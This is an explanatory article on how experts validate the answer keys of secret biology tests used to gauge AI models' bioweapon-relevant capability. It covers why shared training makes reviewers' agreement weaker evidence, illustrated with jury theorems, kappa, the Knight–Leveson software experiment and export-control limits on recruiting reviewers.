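# Expert reviewers of hazardous biology test questions: how small the trusted pool is and what their agreement proves

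## Who checks a secret biology question, and what the check is for

Expert reviewers, or validators, of hazardous biology test questions are scientists who check the tests that AI companies and governments use to find out whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. The models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of the tests are sets of questions about laboratory work. Each question has a recorded correct answer, called the answer key, and a model's score is roughly the share of its answers that match the key.

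A reviewer has to make sure that the answer key is right. Developers keep many of the questions secret, so a reviewer needs both an understanding of the laboratory work and permission to see the questions, and few people have both. The same specialists may write the questions, review them and grade the results. If they all agree on an answer, they may well be right, but they may also have learned the same mistake from the same teachers.

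### Why companies ask their models about viruses

Much of the knowledge used to make a vaccine would also help make a biological weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The same month, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that scientists had not yet reached a consensus on how much danger AI adds.

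Steph Guerra, who heads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, pointed out in the same report that a tester cannot have someone build a bioweapon to see whether the model helped. Even milder laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so testers use questions instead. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives the usual reasoning in a sample passage: specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for novices, troubleshooting is a large part of technique, and a model that troubleshoots like someone with a doctorate might therefore lower that barrier. Each step in this argument is plausible but not certain.

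Governments do this work too. Guerra told an interviewer in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that she had built up the US government's capacity to evaluate models at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million committed by Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

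### Why some questions stay secret

Testers use the word "item" for one question or task in a test. They withhold items for two quite different reasons.

One reason to keep these questions secret is that they can be information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could enable harm. A question about a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus, printed with its correct answer, instructs the reader in that step. McCaslin and colleagues list detailed information on how to acquire a weapon and little-known facts about particular pathogens as examples of such hazards. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues make a point about specialised design software that also applies here: writing a test of a weapons-related task means writing down something about how to do it.

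Most of biology raises no such problem. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) write in *BioTIER* that a "tiny fraction" of information could lead to catastrophe. BioTIER is a set of 542 prompts for checking which requests a model refuses. Their organisation, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, sorts the prompts into topics to restrict, topics for verified researchers and topics for everyone (*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026).

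The other reason is contamination, which applies even to harmless questions. Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If a question and its answer are online, a model may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. In its *System Card* (2026), the report it released with its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic expresses high confidence in two biology tasks because nobody had published the genetic sequences in them.

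But when a test is secret, only people the developer has let in can notice an error in the answer key, whereas any biologist who notices one in a public test can complain. As a partial remedy, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which would then state in the public report what it saw.

### One harmless item, from author to score

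The following test question is invented and safe to publish. A student measures how much baker's yeast has grown in a flask by shining light through a sample, and a cloudier sample gives a higher reading. The undiluted sample reads 1.8. The student then dilutes some of it tenfold, gets a reading of 0.31, and multiplies by ten to get 3.1. Why do the figures differ, and which one should the student trust?

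The correct answer is that the meter reads too low when the sample is very cloudy. Above a certain density, the reading no longer rises in proportion to the number of cells, so 3.1 is nearer the truth. A tempting wrong answer is that the student was careless with the pipette when diluting, so the direct reading of 1.8 should be trusted.

An *author* first writes the question, the answer key and, because the answer is free text, a rubric listing what earns a point. For one of OpenAI's tests, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), experts introduced a mistake into a step of real laboratory protocols, described the outcome and wrote three short-answer questions for each protocol.

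The *reviewer* then checks whether the question is sound and the key correct. A careful reviewer answers the question before looking at the key. If the two answers differ, the author can correct the key, rewrite the question or drop it. McCaslin and colleagues describe good practice with an imaginary test in which two microbiologists write the rubric, two others check it independently, and the team throws out the five questions on which they disagree. This procedure catches disagreements but not errors that the experts share. If the yeast question's author and reviewer both accept the careless-pipette explanation, the wrong answer goes into the key with both experts' approval.

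*Members of the human comparison group* then take the test without seeing the key. Their scores form what testers call the human baseline, which the developer compares with the model's score. Finally, the model answers each question, usually several times, and a *grader* decides whether each free-text answer meets the rubric. The grader can be a person or another language model, but needs to know some biology to recognise a correct answer in different words, such as "the detector is outside its linear range". McCaslin and colleagues warn that a rigid rubric, such as one that rejects an answer in different units, can make a capable model look weak even when the key is fine.

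### When one person does several of these jobs

These roles are separate in principle but can overlap in practice. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with national-security experience of dangerous agents, wrote questions with detailed rubrics on the stages of making a biological threat. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an OpenAI model graded the answers, and the company compared its grades with those of "a trusted biosecurity expert". It then adjusted the rubric and the grading model based on the expert's feedback. This is a sensible way to improve a grader, but it means the expert helped to write the rubric as well as check it, so agreement after the adjustment partly measures how well the grading model imitates one person.

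Organisations, too, can grade one test and help write others. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists the consulting firm Deloitte as grader of an Anthropic trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, some with Claude's help and some without. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 names Deloitte as a co-developer of two other tests, along with SecureBio and a company called Signature Science.

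SecureBio has an even broader role. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio ran its tests on an unreleased OpenAI model, compared the scores with those of experts with doctorates, and had its own virologists question the model by hand. One of the tests was a virology test that SecureBio had developed with the Center for AI Safety. SecureBio stresses that it kept control of its methods, and there is no reason to doubt that it was independent of OpenAI. But because it helped develop the virology test, it lacked the independence from the test's authors that helps in finding errors in the answer key.

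This overlap in roles happens because there are few people to ask, and it isn't misconduct. But each time one person takes on a second role, the test loses a check by someone new to it.

### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose a test has 100 items, the answer key is wrong for eight of them, and the developer treats a score of 80 or more as a cause for concern. Model A answers 84 items correctly, including seven of the eight with wrong keys. Those seven are marked wrong, so it scores 77. Model B answers only 75 items correctly, all of them with sound keys, but it gives the same wrong answer as the key on the eight items with wrong keys, so it scores 83. A developer who trusted these scores would put extra safeguards on Model B instead of Model A.

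If an author types C instead of B in the answer key, the slip mostly lowers scores, since a model that understands the question has no reason to choose C. Enough of these slips will hold scores noticeably below 100%. McCaslin and colleagues quote an earlier analysis that found scores on several public biology tests had levelled off well below 100% and took this as a sign of errors in the tests. A mistake that many biologists share may not lower scores, because models learn from what people write. They are likely to learn the mistake too, and a model that repeats it is marked correct.

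A wrong answer key gives a point to experts who make the same mistake and takes one from those who know better, so it distorts the expert average as well as the model's score. Comparing the two therefore doesn't remove the error. A low expert average might mean that the questions are hard or that some of the keys are wrong, and a reader can't tell which from the average alone.

### What developers decide with the scores

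In its July 2026 card for Opus 5, Anthropic uses such numbers to help assess whether the model meets a threshold called CB-1, which covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. One of the tests is the virology test from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic considers a model's score on it notable if it reaches 0.221, the average for the experts who took the test. Opus 5 scored 0.59. On two longer tasks about acquiring and designing a virus, the mark was 0.80, and the model scored 0.802 and 0.872.

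A gap of 0.002 is small enough for a minor fault in the scoring to matter. A few wrong answer keys could hardly explain the gap between 0.59 and 0.221, though a mistake repeated across many of them might. None of these figures settled the question for Anthropic, which wrote that it could not say with full confidence whether Opus 5 passes CB-1. Anthropic treated the model as if it did, because Opus 5 was more capable than earlier models that had received the same treatment. That treatment came with real-time filters on conversations, controls on who may be exempt from them, and protection against theft of the model.

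OpenAI faced a closer decision in October over GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved laboratories. The model scored 78.3% on a test of hazardous knowledge that OpenAI had built with Gryphon Scientific, or 85.0% if every refusal counted as correct, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI's indicative threshold for "High" biological capability was 80%. The company used the higher score, reasoning that refusals can hide what a model can do, and kept the High rating, which two other tests also supported.

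Scores on tests with an answer key count for less on the gravest question, which is whether a model could stand in for the world's leading specialists in designing a new weapon. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of Anthropic's decision on its later model Claude Mythos 5.1, concluded that most of the decision depended on sessions in which people probed the model and judged the results. Those sessions have no answer key, so the results depend on the experts' judgment.

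### Agreement and correctness

Reliability is how often different reviewers give the same judgement. Validity is whether the judgement is correct, and whether the test measures what its makers claim.

Two bathroom scales from the same factory both read two kilograms too high. A man who weighs 70 kilograms sees 72 on each. The scales are perfectly reliable, but both are wrong. He could find the error by weighing something whose weight he already knows, but a third scale from the same factory wouldn't help.

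Poor reliability is easy to see when experts disagree. In September, Anthropic reported that three chemistry experts had rated, on a scale from 0 to 4, how much help Mythos 5.1 gave. Two put it on a par with a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0, so readers know that at least one of them is wrong. When experts all agree, readers have no such warning of a mistake. McCaslin and colleagues write that high agreement among graders suggests a more reliable test "and supports its validity". Agreement does support validity as long as the graders would not all have made the same mistake, but statisticians cannot determine that from agreement alone, whichever measure they use.

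A lab can easily check the answer to the yeast item by diluting the sample in several steps, counting the cells under a microscope, and seeing which reading was right. For an item about a dangerous virus, the biosafety concerns that rule out a full test of the model can also rule out the experiment that would settle the answer key. Unless someone has already published the result, the reviewers' agreement has to substitute for that experiment, though it is only another judgment that could itself be wrong.

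### Competence and trust

A reviewer has to meet two requirements. The first is competence, which here takes more than a degree in biology. The questions are often about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn at the bench and seldom write down, so a good microbiologist who has never used a particular technique may be no better at checking them than someone who has read the textbooks carefully. As the questions get harder, fewer people can tell whether the answer key is right. OpenAI describes one set of 70 questions as covering expertise that only a small number of experts possess.

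Trust means that the developer or the government is willing to show a reviewer the material, and that the reviewer may lawfully see it and will keep it secret. It depends on confidentiality contracts, security clearances and export law, and also on acquaintance, since a developer will more easily trust an expert it has worked with before. Most people who could be trusted with a secret have never grown a virus, and many of those who have work in another country, work for an employer that would object, or are unknown to the developer.

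The separate roles use up the remaining candidates quickly. Question writers can't usefully review their own questions, and nobody who has seen the answer key can join the comparison group. In the sample passages by McCaslin and colleagues, two microbiologists write a rubric, two more check it, and a panel of five does the grading, which takes nine people with doctorates before anyone recruits a comparison group.

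Actual panels can be much smaller. For its GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get a model without safeguards to produce secret or novel ideas for biological threats. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's account. The two worked in a secure setting and shared no details outside the testing group, because publishing the findings could have drawn attention to something dangerous. They concluded that the model was weak at inventing new threats. They may be right, but no one outside the group can check their work.

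## What agreement among experts can show

When two experts reach the same verdict on material nobody else may see, their agreement is the only evidence outsiders have, and it is sometimes enough. The best argument for trusting such agreement comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who asked how often a jury deciding by majority vote would reach the right verdict.

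### Condorcet's case for the panel

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785 and restated in modern terms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that jurors are competent and independent. Jurors are competent if each has the same probability, greater than one half, of picking the correct one of two options. They are independent if one juror's being right makes it neither more nor less likely that another is. If both assumptions hold and the jury's size is kept odd to avoid ties, the majority is more likely to be right as the jury grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

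Suppose each reviewer judges 70% of answer keys correctly. In a panel of three, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78% of the time. With five reviewers the figure rises to 84%, and with eleven to 92%.

A unanimous verdict is better evidence than a bare majority. If an answer key is as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, three independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time will all judge it correctly with probability 0.343 and all misjudge it with probability 0.027. When all three agree, they are therefore right about 93% of the time. When five agree, they are right nearly 99% of the time.

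Agreement is stronger evidence on free-text questions, because there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose two reviewers answer independently, each is right 70% of the time, and a reviewer who errs is equally likely to give any of ten wrong answers. Both give the right answer with probability 0.49, and both give the same wrong answer with probability 10 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.009, so a matching pair of answers is right 98% of the time. With only two options, it would be right 84% of the time. If experts answered a question separately, before seeing the key, and all gave the same answer, a tester has good reason to believe them.

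### Why people who never met make the same mistake

This arithmetic depends on the reviewers' judgements being independent, and keeping reviewers in separate rooms doesn't guarantee that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "a tempting mistake" to think that votes are statistically independent just because no voter influences another. Voters may have read the same evidence or learned the same concepts and methods, and a hot, noisy room can impair everyone's judgement. Two reviewers of the yeast question from the previous section may never have spoken, but if both trained with supervisors who blamed every odd dilution on the pipette, both will accept the wrong explanation. Learning that one of them got it wrong therefore makes it more likely that the other did too.

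Theorists have tried to save Condorcet's jury theorem by weakening its independence assumption. They require reviewers' judgements to be independent only within groups of items for which the reviewers' shared training and sources are the same, and this may well hold. But the theorem also requires the average expert to be more likely right than wrong. That will fail for some groups of items because the standard textbook is wrong about them, and adding experts then makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

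A later version of the theorem, by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, allows for this. It requires only that circumstances point voters to the right answer at least as often, and as strongly, as to the wrong one. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at the share of cases in which circumstances point to the right answer, plus half of any cases in which they point to neither. If what virologists have in common points them to the right answer on 94 items out of 100 and to the wrong one on six, a vote among a thousand virologists will get about 94 right.

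### What kappa measures

Statisticians have several measures of agreement, of which Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, is among the best known. It corrects a weakness of the plain percentage. If two reviewers each pass 90% of items at random, they will both pass 81% and both reject 1%, and so agree on 82% without having read a word. Kappa is the agreement beyond that level, as a fraction of the most there could be:

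kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these two reviewers agree on 91% of items, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only the agreement expected by chance.

Kappa is calculated only from the reviewers' judgments, so it can't detect an error that all of them share. Suppose two reviewers approve the same 90 answer keys out of 100, and a laboratory then shows that 20 of those 90 are wrong. Kappa would not change. A high kappa does show that the reviewers apply the same standard, which is useful to know if the concern is carelessness or a vague rubric.

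### A test with 150 wrong keys

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 items, 150 (15%) have wrong answer keys. Each reviewer always passes an item with a correct key and passes one with a wrong key 58% of the time. The tester keeps only the items that every reviewer passes.

Suppose first that reviewers err independently, and that each passes all 850 right keys and has a 0.58 chance of passing each of the 150 wrong ones. One reviewer then passes 150 × 0.58 = 87 wrong keys, so 87 of the 937 surviving keys are wrong, or 9.3%. Three reviewers all pass a given wrong key with probability 0.58³ = 0.195, which leaves about 29 wrong keys among 879, or 3.3%. With ten reviewers the probability is 0.58¹⁰, about 0.0043, and the expected number of wrong keys left is less than one.

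The same 58% could also arise if 40% of the wrong keys contained a mistake that no reviewer catches and each reviewer passed any other wrong key with probability 0.3. A single reviewer would still pass 58% of wrong keys, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. But the 60 keys with mistakes that no reviewer catches would survive any number of reviews. Three reviewers would reduce the other 90 to 90 × 0.3³, or between two and three, leaving about 62 wrong keys among the 912 that all three pass. Ten reviewers would remove practically all of the 90, leaving about 60 wrong keys.

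| Reviewers | Wrong keys among those passed, independent errors | Wrong keys among those passed, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 of 937 (9.3%) | 87 of 937 (9.3%) |
| 3 | 29 of 879 (3.3%) | 62 of 912 (6.8%) |
| 10 | 0.6 of 851 (0.08%) | 60 of 910 (6.6%) |

No further reviewers from the same pool can bring the last figure below 6.6%.

The panel with the shared errors also shows higher agreement. In both cases each reviewer passes 93.7% of items, so the chance agreement between two reviewers is 0.937 × 0.937 + 0.063 × 0.063 = 0.882. The independent pair agree on 92.7% of items and the pair with shared errors on 96.2%, which gives kappas of 0.38 and 0.68. Yet 7.4% of the items passed by the pair with shared errors have wrong keys, compared with 5.6% for the independent pair. If both reviewers made every mistake together, kappa would be 1 and the second reviewer would contribute nothing.

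No statistic calculated from the reviews can expose the 60 wrong keys that every reviewer passes. Suppose another test of 1,000 items has only 90 wrong keys, and each reviewer passes each of them with probability 0.3. The other 910 keys are sound and always pass. In the test with shared errors, 910 keys also always pass, but 60 of them are wrong, and the remaining 90 behave as they do in the other test. The reviewers would therefore produce the same pattern of approvals and rejections for both tests. A large panel leaves the tester with no wrong keys in one case and 60 in the other, and she can't tell from the reviews which case she is in. She needs other information, such as an experiment or a batch of errors that she planted herself.

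In this example, extra reviewers stop helping beyond a point but never do harm, because every reviewer passes every right key, so a right key should produce a long run of approvals. Unanimity is more suspicious where honest judges often differ. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) worked through the example of a police line-up in *Too good to be true*. Based on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed a small chance that the police had run the line-up badly, for instance by choosing stand-ins who looked nothing like the culprit, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty.

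Ten witnesses in a row seldom identify the same person in a fair line-up, so such agreement suggests that the line-up was bad. If the odds of guilt start out even and there is a 1% chance that the line-up is bad, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is bad, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues find the same logic in a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all of its judges found him guilty.

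The rates of bad line-ups are assumptions, and reviewing an answer key is a different task from recognising a face. But the experts' low average score on SecureBio's virology test suggests that some biology questions are hard enough for unanimous agreement to be suspicious. If ten such experts all gave the same answer to one of the test's harder questions, a tester should want to know whether they had worked from the same source before being reassured by their agreement.

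### How many independent experts a panel is worth

The decision theorists Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler put a number on what a panel loses through dependence. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give their formula for the simplest case. If n experts have errors that correlate at ρ, the equivalent number of independent experts is

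n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlation ρ is 0 when one expert's error tells nothing about another's, and 1 when their errors rise and fall together exactly.

The formula comes from comparing the precision of two averages. Suppose n experts each estimate a quantity, such as the density of a yeast culture, and each expert's error has variance v, a measure of its typical size. If the errors are independent, the average of the n estimates has error variance v/n. If every pair of errors has a positive correlation ρ, the variance is larger, (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The average of m independent experts' estimates would have error variance v/m. Setting these last two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula, m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

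For five experts at ρ = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the five count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent experts. Ten count as 1.8 and a hundred as 1.98. The upper limit is 1/ρ, which is 2 here, however many people the tester hires. Clemen and Winkler call such limits "remarkably low".

The formula assumes that all experts are equally accurate, that every pair's errors are equally correlated, and that the errors average out to zero over many items. The last condition fails for the bathroom scales in the previous section. Even if their remaining errors were independent (ρ = 0), the average of a thousand such scales would still be two kilograms out. When the conditions fail, there may be no exact number of equivalent independent experts. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) gives an exact number in some cases and only upper and lower bounds in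 others.

The formula is only a rough guide for reviewers, because a decision to pass or reject a key is not an estimate of a quantity either. In the worked example, the mistakes of the reviewers with shared errors correlate at about 0.48 on the wrong keys, so the formula puts the panel's ceiling at just over two independent reviewers. This is close but slightly overestimates the panel, since two independent reviewers would leave 5.6% of the surviving keys wrong and the panel never gets below 6.6%.

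The formula needs a value for ρ, the correlation between experts' errors. Broomell and Budescu collect some correlations from earlier research, but these are between experts' *judgements*. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell, their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. Figures in medicine ran from 0.76 to 0.79, and in economic modelling from 0.82 to 0.96. The high figures in economics don't show that a second economist would add little, because experts can agree without sharing errors. Two forecasters who are always right, for example, agree perfectly and have no errors. Measuring ρ for reviewers of biology items would require knowing the right answers, in which case there would be little need for a panel.

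Broomell and Budescu also modelled why judgements correlate. Experts agree more when the pieces of information they use are closely related and when they give similar weight to each piece. They agree less when they are erratic. A tester therefore benefits from adding a competent reviewer who makes mistakes on different items from everyone else, but not from low correlation alone, which careless reviewers could also produce. The psychologist Robin Hogarth showed in 1978 that adding experts who lower a group's average correlation can help more than adding those with the best individual records. A tester with four virologists from one school of training might therefore do better to add a slightly less accomplished fifth from another school than a top virologist from the same one.

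### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

To find out whether people who work separately make mistakes on the same problems, researchers need a task where they can easily check many answers, such as computer programming. Some engineers make critical software safer by having several people write the same program separately, running all the versions, and using the majority output. This method, called N-version programming, depends on the versions failing on different inputs. Its supporters also proposed using it for testing, by assuming that an output is correct whenever two versions agree, so that nobody has to work out the right answer. A tester who accepts an answer key because two reviewers agree is making much the same assumption.

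Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported what they believed was the first experiment designed to test that assumption. Earlier researchers had sometimes assumed that matching outputs were correct, so they could not have noticed errors the versions shared.

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Students could consult any book but not each other. To be accepted, each program had to pass 200 randomly generated cases. Each program got a different set, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one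 million more cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and an Irvine program, written by a student some 3,000 miles away, failed on all 323 of those cases. Each failed so rarely that, if their failures had been independent, they would have been expected to share less than one.

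Some of the causes were misunderstandings. The program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, and one way is to check whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of the two. Several students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Even the programmer with the most real-time experience, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had several faults in common with others.

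They also suggested a cause unrelated to shared teachers. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who make mistakes tend to make them in the same places. If that holds for biology questions, recruiting reviewers from different countries and traditions will remove some of the correlation between their errors, but not all of it.

The experiment started a long quarrel, mainly with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Avizienis wrote that the results reflected a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and that a stricter method would have removed most of the faults. He and a colleague cited their own study, in which six versions had 82 faults before acceptance, with only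 one identical pair.

Knight and Leveson replied that joint failures should be counted instead of identical faults. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different mistakes, and only the joint failure matters for a majority vote. The UCLA researchers had published no statistical test of independence, and their 64-page specification had prescribed many of the algorithms, which gave their programmers fewer chances to differ.

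The evidence favours Knight and Leveson on independence. According to their reply, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested 20 programs from four universities and also had to reject independence. The group published its work as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The critics were right to question how widely the result applies, since the programmers were students and the programs were short. Knight and Leveson had said themselves that it might not extend to other problems. It was also fair to ask whether a more disciplined process would reduce joint failures, which neither side had tested.

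Whether reviewers err independently is also hard to establish when errors are rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software as reliable as aircraft need. A small biology test presents a similar difficulty because it contains few errors to study. If a tenth of the answer keys in a 70-question set are wrong, even a tester who knew which ones would have only seven errors from which to estimate how often the reviewers err together.

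### What a panel with shared errors still catches

A second reviewer can still be worth the money. In the table that Knight and Leveson published with their reply, a single program failed on average on 0.0007 of cases, while three programs voting together failed on 0.00004, about one-eighteenth as often. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that the vote would have failed on only about 0.000001 of cases, roughly one-fortieth of the observed rate. Voting helped much less in an earlier UCLA experiment in the same table, where it lowered the failure rate only from 0.27 to 0.20, though the inputs may have been chosen for difficulty.

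In the worked example, too, three reviewers with shared errors miss all 60 of the wrong keys that fool everyone, but they catch about 88 of the other 90. Those 90 include ordinary slips, such as a mistyped letter in the key or a value from the wrong row of a table. A careful reviewer will usually notice these slips even if she trained in the same laboratory as the author, because they didn't come from the training. An author may also hold a misconception that his colleagues don't share, and any of them can correct it.

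Disagreement also reveals ambiguous questions. If the yeast question had been only which reading is "better", one reviewer might have taken this to mean closer to the true density and chosen the diluted sample. Another might have taken it to mean less exposed to pipetting error and chosen the undiluted one. Even if they agreed completely about the biology, their different answers would show the author that the wording needs work. Disagreement between reviewers with the same background is especially informative. They would be expected to think alike, so when they don't, there is a good chance that the item is at fault.

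## How secrecy rules narrow the pool of reviewers

Nobody knows how many reviewers with different training a tester could find. One way to estimate the number is to start with all virologists and exclude, one requirement at a time, those who could not review a withheld question about a dangerous virus. A suitable reviewer would have worked with the virus family in question and would have approval to handle dangerous pathogens. For some material, the reviewer would also need a security clearance. Ideally, the reviewer would have no ties to the test's author or the developer. Official American counts exist only for the approvals and the clearances.

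### Counting the people who are left

There is no dependable count of working virologists. The word covers people who diagnose patients, make vaccines or study tomato diseases, and many of them have job titles that don't mention viruses. There is also no count of people with hands-on experience of a given virus family. A tester needs that number most, because skill in growing one virus doesn't always carry over to another.

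The US Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins such as Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and ricin. According to its annual report for 2024, 8,902 people at 230 organisations had approval at the end of that year. Just over half of those organisations, 119, had registered for the agents that the programme considers the greatest risk for deliberate misuse. Eight had laboratories at the highest level of containment.

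Many of the 8,902 approved people could not review a virology question. Approval requires an FBI records check but no test of skill, so the figure presumably includes technicians and animal handlers as well as senior scientists. Many work with bacteria. Of the ten agents that laboratories under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention register most often, only one is a virus. The figure also leaves out people who could review the question, such as retired scientists, specialists abroad and those who work only with a harmless relative of the virus. None of them needs approval to read a question, since the programme controls the agents, not knowledge about them.

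The programme's database lists the people with access and the agents each organisation holds, so officials could probably work out how many people work with each virus family. The annual report divides people only by type of employer, but that still allows a rough estimate for the eight organisations with the highest containment. Five are federal, two are academic and one is a private non-profit. Federal organisations average about 92 approvals each, academic ones 42 and private ones 65, so if the eight are typical of their types, they have about 600 approved people between them. The real figure could be much higher, since these are probably large laboratories, but many of those people may never enter the high-containment rooms.

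Clearances are far more common. An official of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, testified that more than four million people hold one, according to the Subcommittee on Government Operations' *Hearing Wrap Up*. She gave no breakdown by profession, so her figure doesn't show how many of them have experience growing viruses.

No one has counted the experts who have no ties to a test's author or developer. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes "a small group of experts" whom AI companies hire to check their products. One of the best known, the MIT genetic engineer Kevin Esvelt, has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Experts also move between employers. Calvin Zhang was at the data company Scale AI when he wrote a paper with SecureBio researchers on whether language models help novices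 with biology tasks, and he joined OpenAI in June, according to Hindustan Times. Such moves are normal in a young field, but each can give a formerly independent expert a conflict of interest.

Suppose that one in five of the 600 people has worked with the right virus family, and that half of those know the bench work well enough to judge a troubleshooting question. Suppose also that half of the remainder may lawfully see the question and have an employer who agrees, and that two-thirds of those have no conflicts of interest. These requirements cut the pool to 120, then 60, then 30, and finally 20. All four fractions are guesses. If each were half as large, about one person would be left. Much more generous fractions (two-fifths, four-fifths, four-fifths and nine-tenths) would leave about 140. The pool for a question that really requires experience with one such virus is therefore unlikely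 to be more than a few hundred Americans, and it could be a handful.

### When a conversation counts as an export

A tester could find more reviewers abroad, since many of the leading specialists are Canadian, British or from the European Union. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains why American law makes it difficult to recruit foreign specialists, even those who already work in San Francisco.

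The difficulty comes from the "deemed export" rule, which treats the release of controlled information to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. An American who shows a controlled test question to a Canadian colleague in a Manhattan office has exported it to Canada under this rule. The rule does not apply to foreigners with permanent residence, who count as US persons.

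Two sets of regulations determine which biological information is controlled. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover technology with both civilian and military uses, including proprietary information about how to produce Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza virus or ricin. The State Department's stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military technology, including biological agents designed or modified for military purposes. Even an informal conversation with a foreigner about how a model could help turn anthrax into a weapon may fall under ITAR.

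Both sets of rules exempt information that is already generally available, but Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a company's confidential test results usually are not. A model can also combine public facts into information that no single source contains. A tester who withholds a question for safety may need a licence to show it to a Canadian, though they might have been free to discuss it with anyone if they had published it. A withheld question that only repeats a textbook might still qualify for the exemption, but someone has to judge this for every question, and companies face civil and criminal penalties for mistakes.

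A review team might include two Americans, plus a Canadian, a Briton and a Brazilian who are not permanent residents of the US. If a question falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Canadian and the Briton can probably see it without a licence because their countries belong to the Australia Group, which has 43 members and coordinates controls on chemical and biological exports. Brazil is not a member, so the company will probably have to apply for a licence for the Brazilian, which can take a month or more. If the question falls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), all three foreigners need authorisation. ITAR's exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover biological agents.

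AI companies often want their tests finished within weeks. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, they can postpone the release while competitors go ahead, restrict the work to Americans, or take the legal risk. Restricting the work is the obvious choice, but it reduces the team of five to two and removes the people most likely to have trained outside the United States. If the errors of all five correlated at 0.3, they would be worth 2.3 independent experts by Clemen and Winkler's formula. If the two Americans had more similar training and their errors correlated at 0.5, they would be worth 1.3. These correlations are invented, but the rules weaken a review both by removing reviewers and by leaving the ones who are most alike.

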